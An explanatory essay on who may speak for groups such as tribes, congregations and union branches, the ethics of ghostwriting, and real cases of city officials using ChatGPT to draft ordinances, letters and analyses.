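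Consent requires more than a valid vote to adopt a text. Suppose a mining company uses an AI assistant to write a letter of consent and gives it to a tribal council two days before a deadline. If the council follows its rules and votes for the letter, the words become the tribe's. But two days is hardly enough time for the council to study the project or for members to discuss it, so the consent would be neither prior nor informed in any serious sense.

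A people may also have more than one institution with a claim to speak for it. In northern British Columbia, the company behind the Coastal GasLink pipeline signed agreements with all 20 elected First Nations councils along its route, including councils of Wet'suwet'en communities. These councils govern reserves under a system created by Canada's Indian Act. The Wet'suwet'en hereditary chiefs, who hold authority over a much larger territory under Wet'suwet'en law, refused their consent, and in early 2020 their supporters blocked railways across Canada. Hereditary chiefs had also brought the case that became *Delgamuukw* (1997), in which the Supreme Court of Canada set out what Aboriginal title to land involves. Saying that "the Wet'suwet'en" supported or opposed the pipeline was therefore accurate about one institution but misleading about the people.

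Elders hold another kind of authority. Their community may look to them to explain a story, a ceremony or the history of a place without giving them power to sign an agreement. An elected council may be able to sign the agreement but have no right to publish the story. An individual member can speak from experience about life in the community, but membership alone doesn't give them either power. Outsiders tend to overlook this, as the Aboriginal civil servant Jay found.

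The same principle applies to the short speeches that open public events in Australia. Anyone may give an Acknowledgement of Country, which pays respect to the traditional owners of the land, but only the traditional owners, or someone with their permission, may give a Welcome to Country. An AI assistant could draft either speech well, but a visitor without that permission would still have no authority to give the welcome.

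Indigenous researchers have extended this argument to information. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, which they lead, published the CARE Principles in 2019. One of the four principles is "authority to control", meaning that Indigenous peoples should govern data about their communities, lands and ways of life. An assistant that adds details of a tribe's ceremonies to its letter may therefore overstep even if every detail is correct and the council has approved the letter's position.

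### Congregations

A Catholic bishop governs a diocese in his own right and can write to it, or about it, without a vote. A pastoral letter commits the bishop's office but is not evidence of what parishioners think. The rules are stricter when a country's bishops want to teach in the name of their national conference. Under *Apostolos suos*, a letter Pope John Paul II issued in 1998, they must either agree unanimously or reach a two-thirds majority and then get Rome's approval.

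The United Methodist Church's *Book of Discipline* reserves the right to speak officially for the whole church to the General Conference, an assembly of clergy and lay delegates that normally meets every four years. Bishops do not have that right. Church agencies can publish their own views on policy if they label them as their own. A member who testifies to a legislature on the church's behalf may only read out what the General Conference has adopted, without elaboration. Most bodies, as Ludwig observed, leave the wording to a trusted spokesperson, but under this rule even an AI assistant's stylistic edits to the testimony would be a violation.

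Quakers make decisions without bishops or votes, in a meeting for worship where they try to discern God's will together. A clerk listens for what they call the sense of the meeting. According to Quakers in Britain's *General counsel on church affairs*, when the clerk judges that the meeting is close to unity, the clerk drafts a minute while the others wait in silence. The clerk then offers this draft to the meeting, which can accept it, correct it or decide something else. It has no standing as a minute until the meeting accepts it. In Britain, according to Woodbrooke's *Who can make a good clerk?*, members accept a minute with a quiet chorus of "I hope so".

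Quakers in Britain hold that accepting a minute has to be a deliberate act, and that the people who accept it should be those who discussed the matter. They therefore advise against writing minutes afterwards for a later meeting to approve, which is the routine practice in city councils. Once a minute has passed, the clerk may tidy the punctuation but must not change the sense. The minute belongs to the meeting, and only the meeting can amend it. New York Yearly Meeting's *General Business Procedures* describe much the same practice, in which the clerk suggests a minute and the meeting approves it with or without changes.

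The clerk is the closest these traditions come to a drafter who is supposed to add nothing. British Quakers advise clerks to be wary of making their own views known, and to ask the meeting to find someone else if they are deeply involved in the decision. Clerks may write the factual part of a minute beforehand, and may even draft alternative decisions if they are prepared to record one they had not thought of. An AI assistant could do this preparation quite well, but it could not record the decision as the clerk does, because the words are meant to come from having heard who spoke, who hesitated and who stayed silent.

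These bodies treat silence very differently. MRSC's sample rules count a councillor's failure to vote as a yes. UNISON tells branch officers to ask, and not to assume that a lack of comment means agreement. The Quaker guidance warns clerks that silence does not necessarily mean consent, and tells them to give people who disagreed earlier a chance to show whether they can now unite with the minute. Someone may unite with a minute, accepting that it records the sense of the meeting, and still think the decision wrong, so "Quakers in this town all believe" would be a poor paraphrase of a minute that everyone accepted.

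Quakers in Britain require authority from the appropriate meeting for public statements. If events call for a quick response, the Recording Clerk, a senior officer of the national body, can issue a statement after consulting others, as long as it follows an established Quaker position. Individuals must not claim to speak for Quakers as a whole without specific authorisation. Under the guidance, members should also take care at demonstrations, where people may think they are speaking for all Quakers whether they mean to or not.

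Much of a congregation's correspondence doesn't need the group's approval. A Quaker clerk may handle minor matters alone, and nobody expects a minister to call a vote before writing to a bereaved family. The office gives enough authority for such a letter, provided it does not report feelings or decisions that the congregation never expressed.

### What a requester could show

These bodies keep records for their own purposes, so a requester with a real mandate can often show some evidence of it quickly. The table lists the evidence an assistant might reasonably see from each.

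| Body | Evidence that the group adopted a position | Evidence that someone may speak between meetings | What this evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| City council | The resolution, with minutes showing the vote | A council rule or majority vote naming the speaker, and the position to be presented | Whether residents agree |
| Union branch | A signed motion naming the meeting that adopted it | A committee minute authorising the officer, or a rule on urgent action | What members think, unless they voted |
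| Tribe | A council resolution with the secretary's certificate, or whatever form the people's own law uses | A constitutional provision, resolution or customary office that gives the speaker authority | Whether hereditary leaders, elders or families hold authority over the subject |
| Catholic diocese | A letter signed by the bishop | The bishop's written instruction to the person speaking | What parishioners believe |
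| United Methodist Church | A text adopted by the General Conference | The adopted text itself, which the speaker may only read out | Whether local congregations agree |
| Quaker meeting | A minute that the meeting accepted and the clerk signed | A minute authorising the speaker, or an officer's standing authority to restate an established position | Who accepted the minute while still disagreeing |

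## Does it matter that someone else wrote the words?

A signed minute can settle whether the committee adopted its statement, but a member might still object that nobody on the committee wrote it. Long before AI, people objected to ghostwriting, in which one person or body issues text that another wrote. Speechwriters consider it ordinary work and medical journals consider it misconduct, but how much the ghostwriter writes explains very little of that difference.

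### Speeches and company blogs

Alexander Hamilton ghostwrote George Washington's Farewell Address, and the White House has employed speechwriters since the 1920s. In 1961 the communication scholar Ernest Bormann called the practice unethical, a deception of the audience similar to plagiarism. He objected that a ghostwritten speech does not honestly represent the speaker's ability. *The ethics of speechwriting in the contemporary practice of the profession* (Świątczak-Wasilewska, 2024) reviews the replies to him, including three assumptions that Matthew Seeger found behind executives' use of ghostwriters: that executives are too busy to write, that hiring a writer is much like hiring an accountant or engineer, and that audiences somehow know the speaker had help.

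The first assumption explains why ghostwriting is convenient but does not answer Bormann. The second, which resembles some American mayors' defence of their AI-written letters, does not answer him either, because few people judge an executive's character by the company's accounts. The third would answer him if it were true, since listeners who knew about the speechwriter would not take the prose as evidence of the speaker's talent. But another scholar, Tarver, argued that thanking the speechwriter from the platform would spoil most speeches. If audiences knew and did not mind, the thanks should do little harm.

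Świątczak-Wasilewska surveyed twenty speechwriters, twelve of whom worked for governments, and most rejected Bormann's charge. In their view, the speaker owns the speech, works on it with the writer and says only what he or she endorses. The Swedish prime minister's speechwriter described hours of conversation and a boss who objects when a draft misses his meaning. The speechwriters had an interest in defending their trade, so the exceptions they made are more informative. Several saw an ethical problem when speaker and writer barely collaborate, or when a lobbyist or sponsor writes the speech.

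Practice often falls short of this description. Since Lyndon Johnson's presidency, White House speechwriters have often had little contact with the president or with policy discussions. In the 1980s Alan Perlman, newly hired at General Motors, asked a vice president what the chairman should say in a coming speech. According to *Ghosting Authenticity* (Bruss, 2011), the vice president suggested that Perlman give the chairman a first draft. The chairman could still make the draft's ideas his own, but only by reading it and deciding that he agreed. Warren Harding skipped that step in the 1920 presidential campaign. Partway through a speech, he found he disagreed with it and told the crowd he had never seen it before.

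Public relations has similar norms. Gallicano, Brett and Hopp surveyed 291 practitioners about blogs that appear under an executive's name (*Is Ghost Blogging Like Speechwriting?*, 2013). Of these, 71.1 per cent accepted an undisclosed ghostwriter if the executive provided the ideas and approved the text. Among those whose organisations had blogs, 53.7 per cent said that the stated authors did not write them. Gallicano and colleagues warn that a common practice can still be unethical. Critics of ghost blogging argue that a blog offers readers a personal relationship, which an executive cannot delegate.

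The same profession condemns astroturfing, in which practitioners hide who employs them to make support for a cause look spontaneous. Readers of such material rely on the supporters being real and having made up their own minds. If no member of the invented branch has complained about the pay offer, "our members are angry" is closer to astroturfing than to a ghostwritten speech, because it reports widespread anger that nobody has observed.

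### Court papers and journal articles

In the United States, people who represent themselves in court sometimes pay a lawyer to draft their papers. The American Bar Association's *Undisclosed Legal Assistance to Pro Se Litigants* (2007) allows lawyers to do this without telling the court, unless a local rule requires disclosure. The association reasoned that undisclosed help does not affect the merits of the case. It also held that a lawyer who does not sign a document makes no statement to the court and takes on no duty for its contents.

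New York City's bar association had taken the opposite view in 1987, according to the New York Legal Ethics Reporter's *Ethics of Ghost Lawyering*. Judges read the papers of self-represented people leniently, so a judge who does not know a lawyer helped may make allowances the litigant does not need. The American Bar Association replied that effective legal help is obvious from the document, and that ineffective help gives no unfair advantage. Slomowitz (2014) reported that courts that had considered ghostwriting still disapproved of it. AI weakens part of the American Bar Association's reply, because good drafting no longer shows that a lawyer was involved. The rest of the reply holds up better, because a judge has little reason to make allowances for a document that is already clear.

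Scientific journals are far less tolerant because their readers rely on knowing who did the work. In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review concluding that the weedkiller Roundup posed no health risk to humans. It named three scientists from outside Monsanto, Roundup's manufacturer, as authors. In an email that became public during a lawsuit in 2017, a Monsanto employee suggested saving money on another paper by having the company do the writing while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak", and recalled that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way. The journal retracted the review in 2025, after other publications had cited it 614 times (Retraction Watch, *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court*, 2025).

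Many politicians also edit a draft and put their names to it. But regulators treated this review as an independent assessment of Monsanto's product, as Alexander Kaurov, who had asked for the retraction, explained in the Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*. Had they known that Monsanto's staff wrote it, they would have had a reason to check it more carefully. The retraction notice, which Nestle (2026) summarises, also mentions possible undisclosed payments and uncertainty about which parts the employees wrote. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, says the acknowledgments adequately described the company's role. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, want the journal to reverse its decision. The hidden authorship does not prove that the review's conclusion was wrong, but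 it means that readers trusted the conclusion partly because they mistakenly thought the review was independent.

People in all these trades tend to accept a ghostwriter if the named speaker shapes the content, reads it, endorses it and answers for it, and if the audience is not misled about anything it relies on. What an audience relies on depends on the text. An employer reading the branch's letter wants to know whether the committee will act on it, and probably does not care who drafted it. A bereaved family may care a good deal, because they value a letter of condolence partly as a sign that somebody in the congregation thought about them.

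### Can an author write nothing?

People often give an AI assistant a few ideas and no finished sentences, and ask it to write the draft. Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Authorship Without Writing* that this can still be authorship. They compare two imaginary professors, Smith and Jones. Smith gives a junior researcher, Charlie, a thesis, a rough structure and some references. Charlie writes a paper, Smith criticises it, and Charlie revises it. Smith then checks the arguments and references and signs as senior author. Jones does the same with a language model instead of Charlie, and discloses it. Their premises are that Smith counts as an author of her paper and that, if she does, Jones must count as an author of hers. They conclude that Jones can be an author without writing a word.

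The first premise relies on the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which require an author to contribute substantially to the work's conception or data, draft or critically revise it, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for it. Smith does all of this without writing a word of the paper. The second premise holds because Jones makes the same contributions as Smith.

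One could reject the first premise and insist that authors write at least some of the text. Hurshman and colleagues reply that this would deny authorship to thousands of people who gathered and interpreted data for a 2021 paper with more than 15,000 authors. They accept that other fields may need a stricter rule. For example, finding the words is a large part of a poet's work, so a poet who left that to a model would have a much weaker claim to authorship.

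One objection to the second premise is that a model is not a colleague, so Jones trains nobody, while Smith trains a young researcher. Hurshman and colleagues agree that this is a loss but do not think it changes what Jones contributed to the paper. Another objection is that a model does not mean anything by the words it produces. Hurshman and colleagues answer that Jones can make the words express her own intention by accepting them as what she wants to say.

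The two cases differ mainly in responsibility. Charlie the researcher can answer for his own work, but a model cannot, so Jones may have to vouch for every part of the paper. She also has to check more carefully, because models still sometimes invent facts and references. Hurshman and colleagues suggest that a conscientious Jones may even be more of an author than Smith. If Jones signs without checking, she has not revised the paper critically, so she is not an author under the journal editors' rules.

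The argument is convincing for anyone who accepts those rules, and anyone who rejects its conclusion would also have to stop counting many senior scientists as authors. It only concerns who counts as an author, so journals can still discourage AI drafting for other reasons.

Revising a draft properly and taking responsibility for it achieves less for the branch secretary than for Jones. The secretary gave the assistant one idea and no structure, but could still become an author this way. The committee would still have said nothing, whereas Jones signs only for herself. Her draft is also easier to check, since she can look up a doubtful reference, while the secretary can only find out whether the members are angry by asking them.

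Laws are a harder test, because many legal philosophers think that a law needs an author who has authority and intends the text to guide people's conduct. In *The Death of the Legal Author*, Rabanos and Spaić (2026) argue that law can exist without an intention behind its creation, because language models write legal text without any intention and such text can become law. One of their examples is an act that the 35-member city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, adopted in 2023. ChatGPT had drafted it from a councillor's 49-word prompt.

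The Brazilian case shows only that nobody needs to have intended the particular wording before it appeared. The councillors did intend to pass the act. Their votes resemble Jones's acceptance of her draft, although she has studied hers and a councillor may only have skimmed the act. A Massachusetts bill that ChatGPT helped to draft addressed responsibility directly in a section that attributed any errors to its human authors.

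### Do people feel that they wrote it?

Someone can sign a text without feeling that it is theirs. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which 30 and 96 participants used GPT-3 to produce postcards. Participants generally did not consider themselves the authors or owners of the text the model wrote, yet they tended not to credit the AI publicly. Matching the text to their own style did not change this pattern. The more influence they had over the text, the more they felt it was theirs.

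The second experiment compared the AI with ghostwriters whom participants believed to be human. Participants were more likely to say that a human ghostwriter owned the text, but the gap between who they thought owned it and whom they declared as its author was even wider than with AI. So leaving the real writer unnamed is not unique to AI. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and both experiments were run before journals had rules on crediting AI. People might also be more careful when signing for a union than when sending a postcard.

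Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship Drift*, gave 302 participants up to 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words, with GPT-4.1 available in a panel beside the text. Before sending each new prompt, participants rated from 1 to 7 their confidence that they could finish the task alone and their trust in the model. On average, confidence fell by 0.115 points per turn and trust rose by 0.111. These changes are small, as participants averaged fewer than five turns, but they differed greatly from person to person.

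Confidence stayed stable for 171 participants. For another 83, it ended at least two points lower than it started, and they used a larger share of their prompts to ask the model for edits than the stable group did. Another 33 lost confidence and then recovered it. They asked for feedback on their own writing more often than the 83 whose confidence ended lower. Park and colleagues also measured how much of the model's text and how many of its ideas ended up in each essay. Participants with stable confidence had contributed more of the final essay themselves and felt more like its author.

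Participants chose their own prompts, so the study cannot show whether asking for edits lowers confidence or whether people losing confidence ask for more edits. It also did not test how well they checked the model's work. Still, the findings are worrying for anyone who relies on a requester to catch mistakes. A secretary who has begun to doubt their own drafting and trusts the assistant more with every turn seems less likely to question a strike deadline it added.

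### When no one can recognise the voice

A good speechwriter faces a demanding check, because the client can say "I would never put it like that". Perlman, the General Motors speechwriter, studied his clients' wording, their rhetorical techniques and what he called their intellectual character. One American speechwriter told Świątczak-Wasilewska that only the intended speaker should be able to deliver the speech. This check does not work for a committee of nine. Each member expects a joint statement to sound a little unlike them, so they may let an odd phrase through, assuming it came from someone else.

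Familiar phrases may be even harder to catch. When Perlman asked what the chairman should say, he started with what chairmen usually say and worked towards the individual. An assistant that knows nothing about the branch can only write what union branches usually say. The draft may well sound right to all nine members, who have read many union letters, and they could mistake a familiar style for their own position.

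A group's review can also be a mere formality. Under some of these bodies' rules, a council can pass a routine letter in a batch with other business, and two members can commit a committee of nine when only three are present. An individual who signs unread text has plainly failed to review it, but in a committee, the chair may assume that the secretary read the draft closely, while the secretary assumes that the members will correct it at the meeting.

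Large research teams face much the same problem. Hurshman and colleagues discuss Neil Levy's argument that no single member of a very large team can answer for everything in its paper. They suggest that some human author should still be accountable for each part. A union committee could adopt the same rule. The treasurer might vouch for the pay figures, the secretary for the date of the meeting, and someone who has spoken to members for the claim that they are angry. If nobody can vouch for a sentence, the committee should take it out. A committee of nine could follow this rule without every member becoming an expert editor, and it would be much more useful than a vote on a page that few of them had read.

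### Who answers for the words?

Outside fiction, being an author usually means taking responsibility. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the code of the Society of Professional Journalists, under which journalists should take responsibility for the accuracy of their work, and similar rules for computer scientists. Publishers generally refuse to list a language model as an author because nobody can hold it responsible. Duman, van Heerden and Bas (2026) write in *The question of AI authorship* that the human who lends their name to the text becomes accountable for it. Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett report that even when four physicists tried to credit ChatGPT on a paper in February 2026, they needed a person, and listed Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, as co-author "on behalf of" the model.

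In a group, the person who signs may not be the only one responsible. Garcia-Godinez examines proxy actions, such as a landlord selling through an estate agent or a jury giving its verdict through a foreperson. He argues that responsibility for them depends on intentional participation and can fall on both the proxy and those the proxy acts for. If the committee approves a letter that falsely says it consulted the members, the secretary who sends it and the committee members who voted for it have all taken part. If the secretary sends the letter a day before the meeting, the other eight committee members have not taken part. Using an AI assistant doesn't reduce the secretary's part, since the secretary still chose to send the letter.

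Whether words legally bind a group is a separate question. Hobbes left the risk of an unauthorised promise with the outsiders who relied on it, but modern agency law in common-law countries moves some of that risk to the group. A group that has led outsiders to believe someone may speak for it can be bound by what that person agrees to, even if its internal rules forbade the agreement. So a branch that has let its secretary settle small matters with the employer for years may find it hard to disown a letter that accepts 3 per cent, whoever or whatever drafted it.

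In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal considered a case in which software gave the public false information that nobody had checked. A passenger whose grandmother had died asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline's policy, set out elsewhere on the site, did not allow claims after the journey. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer.

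The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Small-claims decisions like this one do not bind other courts, but the reasoning would apply naturally to a union branch that set up an assistant to answer members' questions about a dispute. Blaming the software would be an even weaker excuse for a drafted letter, because somebody in the branch had the chance to read it before sending it.

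## What has happened when AI wrote for public bodies and communities?

Readers of an official letter usually see only the finished text, not the instructions given to an AI or the edits made afterwards. In the United States, reporters have started using public-records laws to obtain officials' AI chats. In autumn 2026 the journalist Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 requests to over 120 local governments. Some refused, many are still searching, and a handful sent screenshots of a few sessions. The city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, sent his whole chat history, which Hsieh describes in Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026).

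### Kingsland's data centre ordinance

Lee Spell has managed Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people, since 2014. He gave Hsieh 1,974 ChatGPT sessions from November 2023 to September 2026, all from a free account that limited which models he could use.

In late 2025 Spell heard talk of a data centre coming to Kingsland, which had no building standards for one. He found regulations that DeKalb County, also in Georgia, was considering. On 23 December he gave them to ChatGPT with the instruction "Rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia". ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. It wrote and edited most of the eventual ordinance, including the preamble, the standards for water and noise, and the rules for testing generators.

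Spell submitted the ordinance, and on 9 March 2026 the council passed it 3–0, with one member absent. Before the vote, one council member praised the work and said, "I don't know who put it together." Nobody had told the council that ChatGPT was the main drafter, according to AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), and the city had no policy on using AI.

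Unlike the invented union secretary, Spell took his draft to the body that could adopt it. But Georgia law requires a public hearing before zoning decisions, and Kingsland had not held one, according to Raw Story's *Reword this without sound like we broke the law* (2026). Spell maintains that the ordinance may not have needed a hearing. The ordinance restricted data centres of more than 100,000 square feet to light and "heavy industrial" zones, although Kingsland's code has no heavy industrial district. Another clause let the city manager, who had requested the draft, waive a requirement for closed-loop cooling, which reuses water. The council might have wanted to discuss this new power.

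Eleven days after the vote, businessman Kirk Tovey asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres. In April Spell met Emily Floore of St. Marys Riverkeeper, an environmental group, and learned that the city had not held a hearing. Later that day, while working on a follow-up email to her, he asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law".

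Tovey withdrew his request after the commander of a nearby naval submarine base urged the city to wait. News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) describes a public notice in which Spell apologised for an "unintentional procedural oversight" and the city proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days. The council later rescinded the ordinance, according to Downing's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (2026).

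Kingsland used ChatGPT for other rules too. While Spell was working on an ordinance about backflow (water running backwards into the public supply), ChatGPT offered to write the full ordinance, then a resolution setting fees, then a staff guide. Raw Story reports that he answered "yes" each time and that the city approved the package almost unchanged two weeks later. It included a $25 annual registration fee, which the city's water superintendent told Hsieh should have been a one-time charge. ChatGPT also produced an anti-discrimination policy from a single prompt, and the city passed it four days later with only the contact details changed.

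Spell told Hsieh that a person reviews every ordinance, and that the city will use ChatGPT's text as written if it needs no editing. He has a point, because a reviewer may read a good draft carefully and change nothing. But people inside the city government could have spotted the annual fee and the missing zone. Any reviewers either did not consult them or did not ask them the right questions.

### Letters from Bellingham and Everett

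An earlier investigation, *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025), drew on thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs that the broadcasters KNKX and Cascade PBS had requested from nearly a dozen cities in Washington State. It focuses mostly on Bellingham and Everett because they responded fastest and most fully, so their officials may not be any keener on AI than those elsewhere.

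In 2024 the Lummi Nation, a tribe near Bellingham, applied for a state grant to hire a coordinator for crime victims. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, sent the state's commerce department a letter of support. Her assistant had given ChatGPT the department's request for proposals and asked it to write the letter and include facts about violence in Native communities in the United States or Washington. About half the sentences in the final letter matched ChatGPT's output fully or partly. The letter included no disclosure that AI had helped write it. The Lummi Nation did not receive the grant, although there is no evidence that the letter was the reason.

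The letter was written about the Lummi Nation rather than by it, so it did not commit the Nation to anything. But it described the Nation as having "a strong history of community leadership" and a deep commitment to its members' well-being, which supporters of almost any tribe could write. The instruction to find facts about Native communities in general was also likely to produce a letter with little about the Lummi in particular. A mayor's assistant writing without AI could have been just as vague, but might have had to ask the Lummi Nation for material.

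Lund says she always reads such drafts from top to bottom, changes "a word or two", and feels that the result is her own. The practitioners who accepted ghostwriting for executives would probably say she can call the letter hers, provided that the ideas in it were also hers.

In a spring 2025 letter, Everett's mayor, Cassie Franklin, urged Congressman Rick Larsen to co-sponsor a bill that would have made it easier for cities to buy drones for law enforcement. ChatGPT wrote the whole letter from a three-sentence prompt by a member of her administration. Franklin could not remember whether her staff had told her this, but said she was "quite comfortable" with them using AI. Larsen had not sponsored the bill when the investigation appeared that August.

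Franklin had the authority to write to Larsen, and her staff would normally have drafted such a letter anyway. A mayor may also be able to state a position on a bill in three sentences. But that leaves room for the assistant to supply most of the reasons, and Larsen would naturally have read those reasons as Everett's own experience of needing drones.

In mid-2024, Everett's IT department sent employees guidance to clearly label AI-generated material released to outside audiences for public policy decisions. Franklin herself said, "I think people would want to know." Yet Sanford found several unlabelled examples from after the guidance went out, including the Larsen letter, and no disclosure in any of the records from either city.

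Washington state guidance called for a disclosure that names the model and the human reviewer and gives the exact prompt (Sanford, 2025, *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up*). Bellingham's IT director took the opposite view, that staff who review a text take responsibility for it and don't need to mention AI. Cascade PBS (2025) found that Seattle requires attribution for significant amounts of AI text but sets no particular penalty for leaving it out.

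The same reporting led to an experiment in Snohomish County, which includes Everett. The county paid 29 randomly selected residents to spend three weekends in 2026 working out recommendations on AI. Each recommendation needed 80 per cent support, according to *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026). One that passed was that the county should disclose when it uses AI to answer emails.

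### Writing for other people to sign

Everett also used ChatGPT to draft letters for other bodies. An employee had it write more than 20 individual letters supporting an application for $7 million from the federal housing department. The intended signatories included the Everett Housing Authority, the county treasurer's office and both of Washington's US senators. The employee also asked for an email template inviting them to sign. The final application contained 23 letters, almost all identical to ChatGPT's drafts.

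Asking the supposed author of a letter to sign it is a reasonable way to get it adopted, and grant applicants did this long before AI. Each signatory could refuse or rewrite the draft. The letters could still mislead the housing department about how independent they were. Twenty-three differently worded letters look like the work of 23 supporters who each thought about the project, whereas 23 copies of one form letter would have made the common source obvious. An AI assistant can vary the wording with almost no effort, so differences in wording are now weak evidence that the supporters thought separately.

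Bellingham's replies to residents had a similar weakness. After heavy snow in February 2025, Bre Garcia complained that her street was too dangerous to drive on. A city employee pasted her email into ChatGPT and asked for a reply "acknowledging the concerns but letting them know we did have crews out plowing". The employee added four words to the result and sent it. Garcia found the reply dismissive even before reporters showed her the ChatGPT log, and afterwards she wondered whether anybody had seriously thought about her email. The employee had chosen the reply's main point, but ChatGPT wrote the acknowledgement of her concerns.

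### The 29 comments

Everett's staff also used ChatGPT to analyze residents' comments on the city's draft comprehensive plan, which sets out future development. ChatGPT grouped 29 of the comments under "high growth" and reported "significant concerns among respondents about the rapid pace of development". An employee who looked at the comments saw mostly support for more housing and higher density, and asked whether the analysis was correct. ChatGPT thanked the employee and offered to redo the analysis.

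If the employee had not read the comments, the city could have told its council that residents were worried about growth when most of those who commented wanted more of it. Planning disputes often involve concern about growth, which may be why the mistake looked plausible. The employee had to read only 29 comments to catch it, but nobody would have noticed it by skimming 20,000.

Everett's staff caught other mistakes in time, such as wrong percentages of residents in each racial group who struggled with housing costs. The council later approved a plan that contained long passages of ChatGPT's text and analysis, and Sanford found no apparent factual errors in the published version. AI drafting and careful review can go together. According to Franklin, many people had checked this document.

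### Two cases from 2023

The city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance that ChatGPT had written from a short prompt by a councillor, Ramiro Rosário. The ordinance stopped the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. It also gave the city 30 days to replace a stolen meter, a deadline that ChatGPT had added. Rosário told his colleagues about ChatGPT only after they had passed the ordinance, because he feared they would not vote on it otherwise. The council's president first called the ordinance a dangerous precedent and later softened his view.

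Vanderbilt University disclosed its use of AI and was criticised far more. In February 2023, three days after a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University, a diversity office at Vanderbilt's Peabody College emailed students about the need to care for one another. A line at the end credited ChatGPT. Students objected that the office had used a computer to write about community because it could not be bothered to reflect on the subject itself. An associate dean apologised for poor judgement, and the college's dean said the message had skipped the usual layers of review.

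More review might have stopped the Vanderbilt email, but it wouldn't have answered the students' main complaint. They wanted some sign that people had thought about what happened.

### Comments in other people's names

The city officials in these cases mostly had the authority to send what they sent. In a campaign against Southern California's air pollution regulator, some of the supposed writers said they had not agreed to anything.

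In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District voted 7–5 against a proposal to phase out gas-powered appliances. The board had received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Most items before the board attract fewer than ten comments. A public affairs consultant, Matt Klink, took credit for the campaign, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that GovTech republished.

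The regulator then contacted about 175 of the named senders to check. Planning Magazine reports that only five answered, and three of them said they had not sent a comment. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 were unauthorised, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. But the replies show that at least some people's names were attached to views they had not chosen to express.

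Whether AI wrote the comments is less certain. CiviClick's chief executive told Canary Media that this campaign did not use AI, and the regulator reached no definite conclusion. A similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area used a platform called Speak4. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten emails went to that region's air regulator in people's names without their consent. The Sierra Club is an environmental group and not a neutral party, but the finding came from the newspaper.

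Board members read such comments to judge how many people care about a rule. A comment written entirely by AI is still useful for this if the named sender approved it, but any comment sent without that approval is misleading.

### Congregations, unions and tribes

Churches have experimented with AI openly. In June 2023 more than 300 people attended a service in Fürth, Germany, that the theologian Jonas Simmerlein had created mostly with ChatGPT. Avatars on a screen delivered the sermon and led the prayers. Some attendees found it impressive and others thought it had no heart. The AI's role was public, and attendees were free not to join in.

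A sermon is usually the preacher's own speech, so a congregation does not have to adopt it. A prayer that begins "we" is closer to a group statement, because the people who say it together make its words their own. In February 2026 Pope Leo XIV told priests in Rome to resist the temptation to prepare homilies with AI, because AI cannot share faith. His objection is about what a preacher owes the congregation, and would apply even if the AI-written homily's theology were perfect.

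It is harder to learn how unions and tribal governments use assistants than how cities do. Public-records laws generally do not cover unions or congregations, and tribal governments set their own rules on what to release. A union branch secretary's chats are therefore much less likely to become public than a city manager's. The Bellingham logs include a request about union organising, but it came from a city employee, who asked ChatGPT to draft a neutral reply to a journalist that included the words "We respect the process".

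### Which failures needed an AI?

These cases involve four kinds of failure: missing mandates, review in name only, invented content and hidden authorship. All four could have happened with a human drafter, but AI makes some of them much more likely.

The air-quality comments are the clearest example of a missing mandate, but campaigners were sending comments without one before ChatGPT existed. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments a federal regulator received in 2017 about internet rules were fake, and many used real people's names without their consent. AI mainly adds to this failure by making every comment read differently, which hides the organiser. Kingsland's missing hearing was a procedural mistake that a human drafter could also have made, although a city attorney writing a zoning law would probably have known to ask about a hearing.

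Nominal review also predates AI. Warren Harding once read out a speech he had never seen. AI makes the problem worse by removing some of the checking that used to happen during drafting. Someone who spends a week adapting DeKalb's rules has to look at Kingsland's zoning map at some point. When a draft arrives in under a minute, nobody has done that work, so the review has to be more thorough than before, but in Kingsland it seems to have been less thorough.

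Invented content is the failure most specific to AI. In the Washington logs, ChatGPT made up passenger figures for Bellingham's airport, cited a state law that does not exist, and referred an Everett finance official to a document that was not there. A human employee might misremember a law but would rarely make one up. Two other errors are less clearly specific to AI. A biased or hurried person could have reversed the summary of the 29 comments, and anyone could have copied another county's zoning categories without checking them. Models have improved since most of these logs, but even a much better one can't reliably describe what a city's residents think unless somebody supplies that information or it has a way to get it.

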